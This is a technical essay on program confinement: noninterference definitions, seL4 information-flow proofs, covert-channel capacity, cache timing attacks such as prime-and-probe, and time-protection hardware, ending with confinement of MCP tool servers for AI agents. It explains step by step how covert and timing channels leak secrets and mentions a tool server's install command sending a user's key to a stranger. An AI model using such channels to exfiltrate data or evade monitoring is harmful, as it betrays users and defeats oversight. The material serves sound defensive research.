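The integrity theorem for seL4 shows that Tax cannot change anything that belongs to Collector. Collector might still learn about the salaries from how the kernel responds to Collector's calls. Noninterference covers this case because it constrains what an observer can see, whatever capabilities anyone holds. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982).

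### Deleting actions from a run

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates the definition of noninterference for a machine on which programs perform actions, each of which returns an output. Every program belongs to a domain, and a policy lists which domains may influence which others. If one domain may not influence another, the first domain's actions must not change the outputs the second later receives.

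To test this, let the machine carry out any sequence of actions *α*, then let Collector perform an action *a* and note the output. Next, delete from *α* every action by a domain that may not influence Collector, and repeat the experiment. The machine satisfies the policy if the outputs match for every *α* and every *a*:

test(*α*, *a*) = test(purge(*α*, dom(*a*)), *a*)

Here dom(*a*) is the domain that performs *a*, and purge does the deleting.

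Lampson's interlock leak fails this test. Let *α* consist of Tax opening the file `data`, and let *a* be Collector's attempt to open it for writing. The attempt fails after *α* but succeeds if we delete Tax's action. The definition therefore rules out the leak even if nobody has noticed that a file lock can carry a bit. The Bell-LaPadula model can miss such leaks. Rushby points out that two of its rules for changing permissions on Multics let information through, because the model did not count the table of permissions as an object.

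Now take two runs, *α* and *β*, that differ only in the salaries. Payroll's action of sending the figures differs between them, and Tax may behave differently as a result. The policy lets neither program influence Collector, so purging removes everything that differs:

test(*α*, *a*) = test(purge(*α*, Collector), *a*) = test(purge(*β*, Collector), *a*) = test(*β*, *a*)

Collector gets the same output whether an employee earns $40,000 or $90,000. The definition is stricter than the company needs, since Collector must also be unable to tell whether Payroll and Tax did anything.

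Nobody can compare all possible runs one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the problem to three conditions on single steps:

- If two states look alike to a domain, its next action returns the same output in both.
- If two states look alike to a domain, they still look alike to it after the same action by anyone.
- An action by a domain that may not influence Collector leaves Collector's view unchanged.

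By induction, the equation then holds for runs of any length. The conditions apply to the machine, not to the code of the programs it runs, so a proof covers every program the tax firm could write, as the EROS proof did.

### Letting a bill through

Suppose Tax may request a charge of $2 per employee through Biller, a billing program both sides trust, which sends the bill to Collector. The policy allows influence from Payroll to Tax, from Tax to Biller, and from Biller to Collector, but not from Payroll or Tax directly to Collector. Such a policy is intransitive because Payroll may influence Collector only through Tax and Biller.

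The definition above cannot express this. It deletes everything Payroll and Tax did, so Biller receives no request and Collector no bill. Any machine that bills for its work would fail the test. Allowing Tax to influence Collector would fix that, but it would also allow Tax to send Collector the salaries.

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of each message passes through the cipher, while the header bypasses it in plain text so that the network can route the message. Information has to cross the device, but only by those two paths.

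Haigh and Young's intransitive form of noninterference deletes fewer actions. An action by Payroll stays in the run if later actions could have carried its effect to Collector by permitted steps. Rushby calls the new function ipurge, and the equation is otherwise the same. It works as follows for Collector:

| Actions before Collector looks | What ipurge keeps |
|---|---|
| Payroll sends salaries, Tax computes, Biller bills | All three |
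| Payroll sends salaries, Tax computes | Nothing |
| Biller bills, Payroll sends salaries, Tax computes | Only Biller's action |

In the last row, Biller acted too early to pass on any information about that month's salaries, so Collector must see exactly what it would have seen without them.

The intransitive form was hard to get right. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, as they recognized themselves, and that Haigh and Young's definition was sound but their theorem for proving that a system meets it was probably false. He had a computer check his own replacement. He shows that transitive policies are exactly the military kind with ordered classifications, and for these the old and new definitions agree.

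Once Biller has acted, however, ipurge keeps all of Payroll's and Tax's earlier actions. If Biller encoded a salary in the amount billed, the machine would still satisfy the policy. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem. So a proof of intransitive noninterference can show that information leaves only through the bill, but the company must still ensure that the bill is harmless, as it did under the EROS theorem.

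### Two programs on which the definitions disagree

Suppose Tax's only capability for anything outside itself is its connection to Payroll, and it can never acquire another. Tax is then confined by the standard of authority, but it shares a processor with Collector, and the kernel always runs the ready program with the highest priority. If Tax has the higher priority, it can stay busy to send a 1 and go idle to send a 0. Collector reads the bit by checking whether it ran between two clock ticks. What Collector observes depends on what Tax does, so noninterference fails. seL4's original scheduler, as its developers knew, did not isolate programs from each other, even though the integrity theorem held.

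For the opposite case, suppose the tax firm keeps its withholding tables in a database program on the same machine, and Tax holds a capability to send requests to it. At the start of each run, before receiving any salaries, Tax requests the complete table for that month and then sends nothing more. The EROS constructor would report an outside connection, and a cautious customer would reject the program. Yet the request is the same whatever the salaries are, and anyone with the source code could prove it.

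A small change would make this second program leak. If it saved work by requesting only the tax bands that the employees fall into, its requests would reveal roughly what the employees earn. Both versions hold the same capabilities, so a check on authority cannot distinguish them.

The best argument for defining confinement by authority is that a customer can check it for arbitrary code. The check looks only at the initial capabilities, and the proofs for EROS and seL4 guarantee that confinement holds from then on. Information flow allows no such general check. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, note that no analysis of a program's text can determine in every case whether the program is noninterfering. A program might run a long computation and send out the first salary only if the computation ends, so predicting the leak would mean solving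 the halting problem. Monitoring the program as it runs is not enough either, because a monitor observes only one run, and noninterference depends on what the program would have sent if the salaries had been different.

The customer, however, cares about information flow. The company wants to keep the salaries from the tax firm, and a limit on capabilities matters to it only as a means to that end. Rushby adds that definitions based on access control describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate. The shared processor is such a case. A customer who defined confinement in terms of authority would have to call a program confined even while it leaked information through the processor.

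Lampson's definition was about what a program can transmit, so noninterference is closer to it. Authority is better understood as a test for noninterference, and Rushby proves a theorem about when the test is good enough. Let alter(*u*) be the storage locations that domain *u* can change and observe(*v*) those that *v* can see. The main condition is:

if some location is in both alter(*u*) and observe(*v*), the policy lets *u* influence *v*

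The machine must also respect these sets, so that no action returns or uses information from a location its domain cannot observe, or changes one its domain cannot alter. Under these conditions the machine satisfies intransitive noninterference. An analyst looks for the same pairing in Kemmerer's table by searching a row for both an M and an R.

The theorem also explains why the first program passes the check on authority. The kernel's record of which programs are ready to run is a location that Tax can alter and Collector can in effect observe, but no capability refers to it. To extend a result about authority to noninterference, a proof has to account for every such record in the kernel.

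### The information-flow proof for seL4

In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) carried out such a proof and extended it to the kernel's C code. They divided the system into partitions, which can each contain many programs, and derived the permitted flows from the access policy that the integrity theorem uses.

The derivation takes two steps. The first works out each partition's extent, which is everything it can directly learn about, including memory it can read and anything the kernel consults during a call and reveals in the result. The second allows information to flow from one partition to another if the access policy lets the sender affect anything in the receiver's extent. Suppose the withholding tables are in Collector's partition, and Tax can only read them. Tax's extent then includes Collector, so information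 may flow from Collector to Tax. Tax cannot affect anything in Collector's extent, so no information may flow back.

The scheduler gets its own partition, which may influence all the others, but none of them may influence it. Without this rule, information could pass from any partition to any other through the scheduler.

In simplified form, the theorem concerns any two states *s* and *t* that the system can reach, any partition *p*, and any number of steps *n*. A step is either everything the running partition does between one timer tick and the next, or the scheduler's handling of a tick. Let sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) be the partitions that may send information to *p* during the next *n* steps from *s*, including *p* itself:

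if *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler's state and on every partition in sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then after *n* steps they agree on *p*

For the salary file, *s* and *t* differ only in the salaries in the partition that Payroll and Tax share, and *p* is Collector's partition. Collector's partition will have the same contents in both cases, however long the system runs.

This property, called nonleakage, is slightly weaker than the definition with purge. It hides what happened in another partition but not that the partition ran, because the schedule is fixed in advance and every partition may know it.

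The theorem holds only for systems set up under several restrictions:

- *Scheduling.* On a single processor, the partitions take turns in a fixed order, for fixed lengths of time. The kernel still uses priorities to choose among the programs within a partition.
- *Interrupts.* Only the timer may interrupt the processor. A driver for any other device has to keep checking whether the device needs attention.
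- *Devices.* No device may access memory directly, and partitions must not be able to communicate through an external device.
- *Connections.* Partitions cannot pass capabilities to each other, and nobody can remove a channel between partitions once the system is running.

Murray and colleagues say that such limits on interrupts, devices and connections are common in separation kernels, which are small kernels built to keep partitions apart. Most of those kernels offer no services after initial setup, but programs inside a seL4 partition can still create objects, exchange capabilities and destroy subsystems. A partition can even run a modified Linux with its applications.

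### Channels the proof uncovered

Removing connections is banned because deleting a capability can leak information, which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability for it, so the effect of Collector deleting a capability depends on whether Tax still holds one for the same object. Suppose both have capabilities for a page of the tables. Tax deletes its capability to send a 1 and keeps it to send a 0. Collector then deletes its own and could read the bit by, for example, checking whether it can reuse the memory. The researchers closed the channel by having the setup program put a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a table nobody can access, so that no partition can ever delete the last one.

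They also found that the kernel did not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, which is why the theorem allows only the timer interrupt.

Other potential channels lay in the gap between the specification and the C code, which the integrity researchers had warned about. The specification sometimes left the kernel a free choice. Code that based the choice on a salary would still match the specification, even though the result revealed something about the salary. Through the proof, the researchers found each place where a program could see the outcome of such a choice. They had to replace these choices with exact rules and then repair the earlier proofs.

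The C code stayed the same except for the new scheduler and one minor change that made verification easier. Murray and colleagues take this as some evidence that careful design had already made the kernel secure. That is reasonable, but they dealt with the deletion and interrupt channels by restricting the setup rather than rewriting the kernel, so a system that ignores those restrictions still has the channels.

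The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work. The proofs took about 26 person-months, removing the free choices from the specification took 23, and the scheduler took two. The total was about five times the effort of the integrity proof, but far less than the roughly 25 person-years spent on the original proof of the C code.

### Time outside the model

The machine model behind the theorem represents time only as a count of timer ticks, so the proof does not cover channels that depend on finer timing. Murray and colleagues name several that existed in the kernel. Partitions share the processor's caches, so Collector can time its reads of memory to learn what ran before it. The new scheduler adds another channel because the kernel switches interrupts off while it handles a call. If Tax makes a long call just before its turn ends, Collector's turn starts late, and Collector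 can detect the delay with only an accurate clock.

Each channel has a known remedy. The kernel can clear the caches at every switch, or refuse calls near the end of a partition's turn. These remedies reduce performance, and the researchers left the choice to whoever deploys the system. They doubted that anyone could fully remove timing channels on modern commodity hardware and thought it more realistic to reduce how fast they leak information.

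The proof can also miss storage that the hardware model leaves out. If developers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them at each switch, Tax could leave a salary in one for Collector to read. The proof might still succeed, because the kernel never reads those registers. A proof of noninterference can cover channels nobody has thought of, but only if they can arise in the model.

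### Running the program once per level

None of this helps with a program that has a legitimate outside connection and whose code the customer cannot inspect, such as the version of Tax that queries a database. Devriese and Piessens proposed secure multi-execution, a way to make any program noninterfering without analyzing it. The system runs a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy and controls what each copy can read and send.

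With two levels, the rules are as follows:

1. The low copy receives public inputs as usual, but a dummy value in place of every secret one.
2. The high copy receives the secret inputs. When it needs a public input, it waits until the low copy has read it and then uses the same value.
3. Only the low copy's public outputs leave the system. The system discards the high copy's attempts to produce them.
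4. Only the high copy's secret outputs count, and the system discards the low copy's.

Their example is a script in a web mail page that reads the user's message and requests an image from an outside site, putting the text of the message in the image's address. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy requests the image but puts only the value "undefined" in the address. The high copy has the message, but the browser never sends its request.

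For the salary file, the low copy of Tax can contact the tax firm's database but doesn't have the salaries, and the high copy has the salaries but can reply only to Payroll, so neither copy can leak them. Secure multi-execution thus guarantees a limit on information flow by dividing up authority, though it has to run the program twice.

In the version that requests the complete table, the low copy fetches the table, the high copy reuses it, and Payroll gets the right amounts. The version that requests only the relevant tax bands can fail because the low copy, which receives no real salaries, may never request the band that the high copy needs. The high copy then waits forever and the company gets no result, but the salaries stay secret.

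Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems for a small programming language. The first is that if two sets of inputs to any program agree on everything public, the public outputs also agree after any number of steps. This rules out leaks through how long the program runs or whether it finishes, provided that the low copy always goes first and never has to wait for the high one. Time in the proof is a count of steps, so the theorem does not cover delays from a shared cache when the copies run in parallel.

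By the second theorem, if a program is already noninterfering, including in whether it finishes, and its normal run ends, secure multi-execution produces the same outputs as that run. The researchers say that no combination of code analysis and monitoring can achieve both results. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) observes that all known methods of enforcing noninterference without disturbing programs that already satisfy it rely on running them more than once.

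To measure the overhead, Devriese and Piessens built a model browser on Mozilla's JavaScript engine and ran Google's benchmarks on a dual-core computer. Running the copies one after the other generally multiplies the running time by the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. Some programs finished sooner than in a normal run, because the two copies could wait for input and output at the same time. They simulated those waits with a ten-millisecond pause in every input or output call, so the gain in a real browser could be different.

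Secure multi-execution also changes unsafe programs without warning. Its customer may see only a missing or strange result, whereas a KeyKOS customer learns from the factory that a program has a hole. Someone must also decide which inputs and outputs are public. A bill of $2 per employee has to come from the low copy, which cannot read the employee file, so the company would have to supply the number of employees as a public input, much as Lampson's masking rule had the customer determine the bill. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the technique to declassification, the deliberate release of chosen secrets, which could let the high copy release the count.

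## Measurement: how much covert channels carry

The EROS theorem leaves out time, and the information-flow theorem for seL4 does not cover timing differences smaller than a clock tick, so researchers measure the remaining timing channels by experiment. They write one program to send and another to receive, and count how many bits arrive correctly each second. A customer can then compare that rate with the amount of data at risk.

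### Finding a channel to measure

An analyst has to find a covert channel before measuring it. Millen recalls that people preferred Kemmerer's shared resource matrix to the automatic flow analyzers of the time. The analyzers needed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing. An analyst could fill in the matrix from a summary of commands, although this was not recommended.

The table below applies the method to a small machine on which Tax and Collector share a disk. R and M again mark the operations that read and modify each attribute.

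| Attribute | Read a page from disk | Write a page to disk | Take a free page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the withholding tables | R | M | |
| Free pages in the company's space bank | | | R, M |
| Position of the disk arm | R, M | R, M | |

Every row has both letters, so every row is a candidate. Tax may not write to the withholding tables, so it cannot send anything by changing them. Collector has no capability for the company's space bank, so it cannot detect how many pages are free. That leaves the disk arm, which carries the reading head across the disk. Any program that reads a page moves the arm, and a read takes longer if the arm has farther to travel. Tax can therefore send a bit by reading a page near one edge of the disk or the other, and Collector can receive it by timing a read of its own.

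Collector can manage without a clock if the disk always serves the waiting request nearest to the arm. Collector requests one page at each edge at the same time and records which arrives first. This explains how the disk-arm channel, which Millen credits to Schaefer, could count as a timing channel with a storage exploitation.

### From error rate to capacity

To measure a channel, the researchers send a random sequence of bits and compare it with what arrives. The raw rate overstates what the channel carries, because the sender has to spend some of the bits on correcting errors. If the raw rate is *r* bits a second, and each bit arrives wrong with probability *p* whether it is a 0 or a 1, the capacity is

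*C* = *r* × (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*(*p*) is the uncertainty that remains about each bit after it arrives. It is 0 if there are no errors and 1 if half the bits are wrong, since the receiver could then do as well by tossing a coin. At rates below the capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes.

If a channel has a raw rate of 10 bits a second and an error rate of 10 percent, *H*(0.1) is about 0.47, so errors reduce the capacity by almost half, to about 5.3 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 48 seconds.

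Published rates are therefore hard to compare without their error rates. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) lists several earlier channels, including one that ran at 858 kilobits a second with 5.85 percent errors and another at 966 with 0.22 percent. By the formula, their capacities are about 580 and 940 kilobits a second, so the slower channel's capacity is nearly 40 percent lower, although its raw rate is only 11 percent lower.

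A channel can also carry more information at a faster setting, despite the extra errors. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between two programs on separate graphics processors in one server. The sender transmits a 1 by copying bursts of data to the server's main memory and a 0 by staying quiet, while the receiver times its own small transfers. At 20 bits a second, a 512-bit test sequence arrived without error. At 50 bits a second, 0.5 percent of the bits were wrong, and at 100, about 9 percent were. The researchers call only tens of bits a second reliable, but the fastest setting has the highest capacity, about 56 bits a second.

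The run had no errors in 512 trials, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. This is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence, from a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials.

The same problem makes it hard to certify that a channel is closed. If a defense destroys the channel completely, the receiver can only guess, but it might easily guess 516 of 1,000 bits correctly. The formula would then report a small capacity, about 0.0007 bits per bit sent. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that an estimate based on accuracy alone can never show a channel as fully closed. It recommends computing the mutual information, which measures how much the received bits reveal about the sent ones and is exactly zero if, for example, the receiver always outputs the same bit. Even then, the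 result applies only to the receiver that the researchers tested, and one that examined the same signal differently might still recover something.

### The Orange Book's limits

The American military's evaluation standard, known as the Orange Book, set limits on the rates of covert channels. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, summarize them by class. From class B2 upward, a design had to avoid storage channels faster than one bit a second, and the system had to be able to record the use of any faster than a tenth of a bit a second. Class B3 extended both rules to timing channels, and class A1 required a formal method of searching for channels. Millen maintains that these limits were only guidelines. He adds that the standard treated 100 bits a second as a high rate because many terminals, by which its writers meant teletypes, ran at about that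 speed.

We can use the capacity formula to judge these limits against particular secrets. The second column below is for a 256-bit key, and the third is for the company's 40 salaries at 17 bits each.

| Capacity | 256-bit key | 40 salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 0.1 bits a second | 43 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 0.01 bits a second | 7 hours | 19 hours |

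Under the standard, channels below one bit a second were acceptable in most environments. That limit is reasonable for bulky data, since a gigabyte would take more than 250 years to leak at one bit a second. It does not protect a key, which would leak in a working day even at a hundredth of that rate and may be all an attacker needs to read the gigabyte.

Proctor and Neumann objected to tolerating slow channels. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly a secret leaks rather than whether it does. They allowed two exceptions. Battlefield data may lose its sensitivity before a slow channel can deliver it, and where an organization can put a price on its data, exploiting the channel may cost more than the data is worth. Neither exception fits salaries well, because an employee's pay stays sensitive for years.

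Adding noise to a covert channel only delays the leak. Proctor and Neumann give the example of a channel that delivers one bit about every seventeen minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. An attacker who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question needs it sent repeatedly, and can be 99 percent sure of it after about five hours.

Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel used a related defense called fuzzy time, which made the system's clock slightly and randomly wrong so that programs could not time events precisely. If this raised the error rate of the 10-bit channel from 10 to 40 percent, the channel's capacity would fall from 5.3 to 0.29 bits a second, and the key would take 15 minutes to leak instead of 48 seconds. Fuzzing the clock alone would not stop a Collector that infers the disk arm's position from the order of two replies. Millen describes a cruder remedy, an adjustable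 setting that adds some milliseconds to every system call. An administrator can use it to make the channels as slow as desired, but it slows the rest of the system too.

Proctor and Neumann wanted to remove covert channels by sharing less. Each processor would handle data of only one classification, and only specially designed disks and network units would be shared. According to Millen, nobody built the system, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the comfortable belief that it could not be done. Millen's only report on malicious use of covert channels is that Bob Morris answered "Yes" when asked at a workshop whether it had happened.

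### Timing channels on a verified kernel

A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Programs that take turns on one processor share it, even if they have no memory in common. Tax can use it to send a bit to Collector by a technique called prime-and-probe:

1. Collector reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. Tax takes its turn. To send a 1, it reads a large block of its own data, which pushes Collector's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it leaves the cache alone.
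3. Collector reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

In *The last mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) studied a cache channel of this general kind on seL4 and a remote attack that times a server's responses to learn about the encryption library OpenSSL. They collected 2,000 hours of observations on several processors and tested three defenses. The first, cache coloring, gives each program its own part of the cache. The second switches between programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, which resembles Lipner's virtual time. The third sends a server's responses at predetermined moments.

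The defenses had worked very well on processors a couple of generations older, but they were weaker on newer ones, which also had new channels. Cock and colleagues attribute this to a trend toward imprecise events. For example, switching after a fixed number of instructions requires the processor to interrupt a program at exactly the right instruction. If the interruption is slightly late by a varying amount, that variation can carry information.

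The seL4 proofs show that Collector receives nothing, but these results show information reaching it on the same kernel. The two are consistent only because the proofs use a model with no cache and no fine clock. A working channel is conclusive evidence that the real machine does not confine information, even if the model has been proved to. The measured rate is a minimum, since a better code or a quieter machine might carry more.

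A failed attempt to send data is much weaker evidence, because it rules out only the methods the researchers tried. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examines caches that save space by compressing lines of data. The time it takes to decompress a line can itself serve as a covert channel. This channel carried about 2.9 megabits a second with about 1 percent errors, thirteen times the rate of prime-and-probe in the same evaluation. An engineer who had tested such a cache only with prime-and-probe would have badly underestimated the leak.

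New defenses can add channels too. Ramkrishnan and McCamant (2025), in *Shield Bash*, combined two proposed hardware defenses against different attacks. One disguises how long it takes to reach data in another processor's cache. The other brings information about that data into the processor core, where the disguise does not apply, and a program can use this information to detect whether the data is in the other cache. They demonstrated the timing difference in a simulator, not on a manufactured chip.

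### Dividing the hardware between programs

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) tries to remove the sharing that makes these channels possible. It argues that an operating system, which already uses memory protection to keep programs out of each other's memory, should provide the equivalent for time. The operating system would have to either divide any hardware state that two groups of programs share, or reset it before it passes from one group to the other.

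They divided the large caches by coloring. A memory page's address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that use the same part have the same color. A cache of size *S*, with pages of size *P* and *w* places where each line can go, has *S*/(*wP*) colors. For example, a 1-megabyte cache with 16 places per line and 4-kilobyte pages has 16 colors. If Tax gets only pages of eight colors and Collector only pages of the other eight, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. A typical 32-kilobyte first-level cache with 8 places per line has only one color, so the kernel cannot divide it this way.

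The kernel therefore has to flush the small caches when it switches between groups, along with the processor's other records, such as those it uses to predict which instructions come next. But flushing takes longer if Tax has changed a lot of data, because the processor first has to write the changes back to memory. Collector could then read a bit from how late its turn starts. To prevent this, the kernel always waits until the slowest possible flush would have finished. If that takes 50 microseconds and a particular flush takes 20, the kernel waits another 30.

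The kernel's own code and data also occupy the cache. Ge and colleagues gave each group its own copy of the kernel, created from memory that the group supplies, and made the kernel use the few remaining shared records in the same way every time. Device interrupts can also carry a few bits per switch, so the kernel must assign them to particular groups or disable them.

Ge and colleagues found the method effective at low overhead, within the limits of the available hardware. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 processor and both Arm processors in this line of work had no instruction to flush many of their internal records, and sometimes no way to turn off the feature that kept them, so some channels stayed open whatever the kernel did. The x86 processor could also flush its first-level cache only by flushing every other level too, which takes too long.

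The method also restricts how people can use the machine. The colors split the cache into equal, fixed shares, so a program that needs little cache wastes some of its share. Two groups cannot share even read-only pages. If a core uses hyperthreading to run two programs at once, both must come from the same group. To confine a program like Tax, Ge and colleagues also required that only one group run at a time across the whole machine, because otherwise Tax could signal through the memory bus. They thought no current hardware could prevent such signaling. The channel between graphics processors described earlier is one example of what can pass through a server's memory system when programs run at the same time.

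### Hardware that can forget

Since software could not clear all of a processor's state, researchers added an instruction to do it. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added `fence.t` to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, and used it with an experimental version of seL4. The instruction clears the vulnerable state and makes the time a switch takes independent of what ran before. According to Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, it eliminated every known channel of this kind on that processor. The instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4 percent and took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, which the kernel had to do anyway.

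CVA6 executes instructions in order. Faster processors reorder them and keep far more hidden state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the instruction for one of these faster processors, the RISC-V OpenC910, which reduced performance by 1.0 percent.

These low figures weaken the argument that customers must tolerate timing channels because closing them would add too much overhead. But the figures come from open processor designs that researchers can modify, and a company cannot add an instruction to an x86 server it already owns. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, states that complete protection is not possible on current hardware. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add `fence.t` to the architecture.

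### Proving that time protection works

Testing `fence.t` against all known channels cannot rule out an unknown one, so the researchers also want a proof. In 2019, *Can We Prove Time Protection?* claimed that such a proof was possible for any hardware that honored a suitable contract with the operating system. The contract specifies which state the system can divide and which it can reset.

The difficulty is that timing depends on exactly which memory addresses a program uses and in what order, and the details vary between processors that run the same code. Manufacturers keep them unspecified so that they can change their designs. Buckley and colleagues avoided predicting the order. For each group of programs, they took the set of all addresses that the hardware might touch while the group runs, including any the kernel touches on its behalf, and called these the touched addresses. The main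 condition is

touched addresses of a group ⊆ addresses assigned to that group

They then proved their result for every sequence of reads, writes and flushes within the set. If every address that might be accessed during Tax's turn lies within Tax's colors, no order of access can disturb Collector's part of the cache. The flush and the fixed waiting time prevent the remaining interference. The set can safely be larger than necessary, as long as it stays within the group's addresses.

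The theorem establishes time protection for any system whose model keeps to the touched addresses and whose hardware meets the contract, but in 2023 nobody had shown that seL4's full model kept to those addresses. The theorem also assumes complete isolation between groups and a single core without hyperthreading, and it leaves out state beyond the chip, such as memory controllers.

Connecting the theorem to seL4 proved harder than planned. Sison explained in the talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2 September 2026) that the first approach updated the set of touched addresses as the kernel ran. Many existing proofs assumed that nothing changed at those points, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had fixed the first ones. The C code also touches addresses that do not appear in the abstract model.

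The team now fixes the set for each group in advance and is proving that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September, that proof was still in progress for the abstract model. For the lower levels, Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025) and argued that it would scale to the rest. The work was delayed partly because the project stopped when a grant ran out and restarted only after new funding in January 2025.

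### The withholding tables again

Complete isolation would not work for the tax program, because Tax has to read tables that Collector can update. Tax cannot write to the tables, but if the two programs share the memory, Tax's reads can push lines of the tables out of the large cache. Collector can then detect from its own slower access that Tax has read them.

Sison's talk compares three ways to prevent this on existing hardware. The kernel can copy the tables between separate buffers at each switch, which eliminates the channel in tests but adds about 19 to 34 percent overhead per page. It can reserve some colors for shared memory, but a typical Arm board has only 16, and the kernel must still reset those parts of the cache at every switch. Or it can reset them in software by loading the same data each time. This still leaks if the buffer is larger than the number of lines that one part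 of the cache can hold, because the cache discards lines seemingly at random. To prove that loading data works, the researchers would need to know the rule for discarding lines, which manufacturers do not normally disclose.

The group has therefore turned to a RISC-V design, Cheshire, whose last-level cache can be divided into parts of different sizes and flushed one part at a time. In September 2026 they were still adding the fixed waiting time that such a flush needs.

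A kernel proof would then depend on the hardware contract, and a mistake in the processor could invalidate the proof. Trustworthy Systems says that the German company PlanV will formally verify the implementation of `fence.t`. *Granite* (2026) presents a more general way to prove that a processor design introduces no timing channels beyond those its contract permits. It is meant to be combined with proofs about software, so that customers would no longer have to trust the contract between hardware and software.

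## Applying the 1973 rules to the tools that AI agents call

The tools that AI agents call are a modern counterpart of Lampson's borrowed program. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model only produces text, but the agent lets it act by running other programs, called tools, at its request. A tool might search a database, send an e-mail or compute a tax table.

A tool server is a program that offers such tools. Many agents reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

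### From a request to a tool call

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes a host, which is the application the user runs, and servers, which can be local programs or remote services. The host keeps the conversation with the model and opens a separate connection to each server. Suppose the tax firm publishes Tax as a tool server, and a payroll clerk asks an agent for this month's withholding:

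1. The host asks each server what tools it offers. The tax firm's server replies with a name, a description in plain language and the inputs that Tax expects.
2. The host gives these descriptions to the model, along with the clerk's request.
3. The model writes a request to call Tax with the salaries as arguments.
4. The host sends the request to the server, which runs Tax and returns the table of amounts.
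5. The host adds the table to the text that the model reads, and the model either requests another tool or answers the clerk.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them by itself. The page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

MCP also uses the word "capability", but for a feature that a client or server declares it supports. Declaring a capability does not grant any access.

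### The three parties

In Lampson's terms, the user is the customer, the tool is the service, and the tool's publisher is the owner. In an agent, the host makes the call, but the model selects the tool and the data to send it. The model therefore acts as a caller that may pass information from one tool to another.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, report that local tool servers often run unconfined, as ordinary processes with all the agent's privileges on the machine. Tax could then read the employment contracts next to the salary file, a problem Lampson regarded as solved in 1973. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page recommends that clients start local servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, and let users grant further access explicitly. The sandbox also has to cover the command that starts the server. In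 one of the page's examples, that command installs a package and then sends the user's private login key to a stranger.

### Three cases

How far Lampson's rules can apply depends on where Tax runs and what it must contact. Tax could be a local program with the withholding tables built in, a local program that must contact an outside service, or a remote server on the tax firm's own machine.

| Rule | Local, no network | Local, contacts a service | Remote |
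|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Needed only if someone else can reach what Tax saves | Needed, because saved data can leave in a later request | The customer cannot enforce it |
| Total isolation | Possible, except for calls on the kernel | Impossible | Impossible |
| Transitivity | The sandbox must cover every program Tax starts | Fails at the outside service | Fails at Tax itself |
| Masking | Tax sends no bill or request | The customer must determine each request | The customer determines only the arguments |
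| Enforcement | Matters if a receiver runs on the same machine | Must also cover the timing of requests | The customer cannot enforce it |

#### A local tool that needs no network

The company can confine this version of Tax in Lampson's sense. The host starts it in a sandbox with no network access, supplies the salaries, and reads the table from its output. MCP lets a local server exchange messages with the host through standard input and output, which also keeps other programs from calling the server. If Tax listened on a local network port instead, other programs might be able to call it and collect the salaries.

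*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session. The same process therefore receives the inputs of every call. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, but servers may still keep data between calls. As in KeyKOS, keeping data is harmless as long as only the company can reach it.

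However, Tax might save the salaries in a folder that another of the tax firm's tools can read. If that tool has network access, it can send them out. Aun and colleagues' attacks include one that uses such a pair of tools. A new version of Tax could also send out the saved salaries if it asks for network access and the company agrees. The company should therefore give Tax a private folder and empty it before changing Tax's permissions.

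Tax could still signal by varying the load on the machine, but only to a receiver that can observe the machine, such as another tool from the same publisher.

#### A local tool that must contact a service

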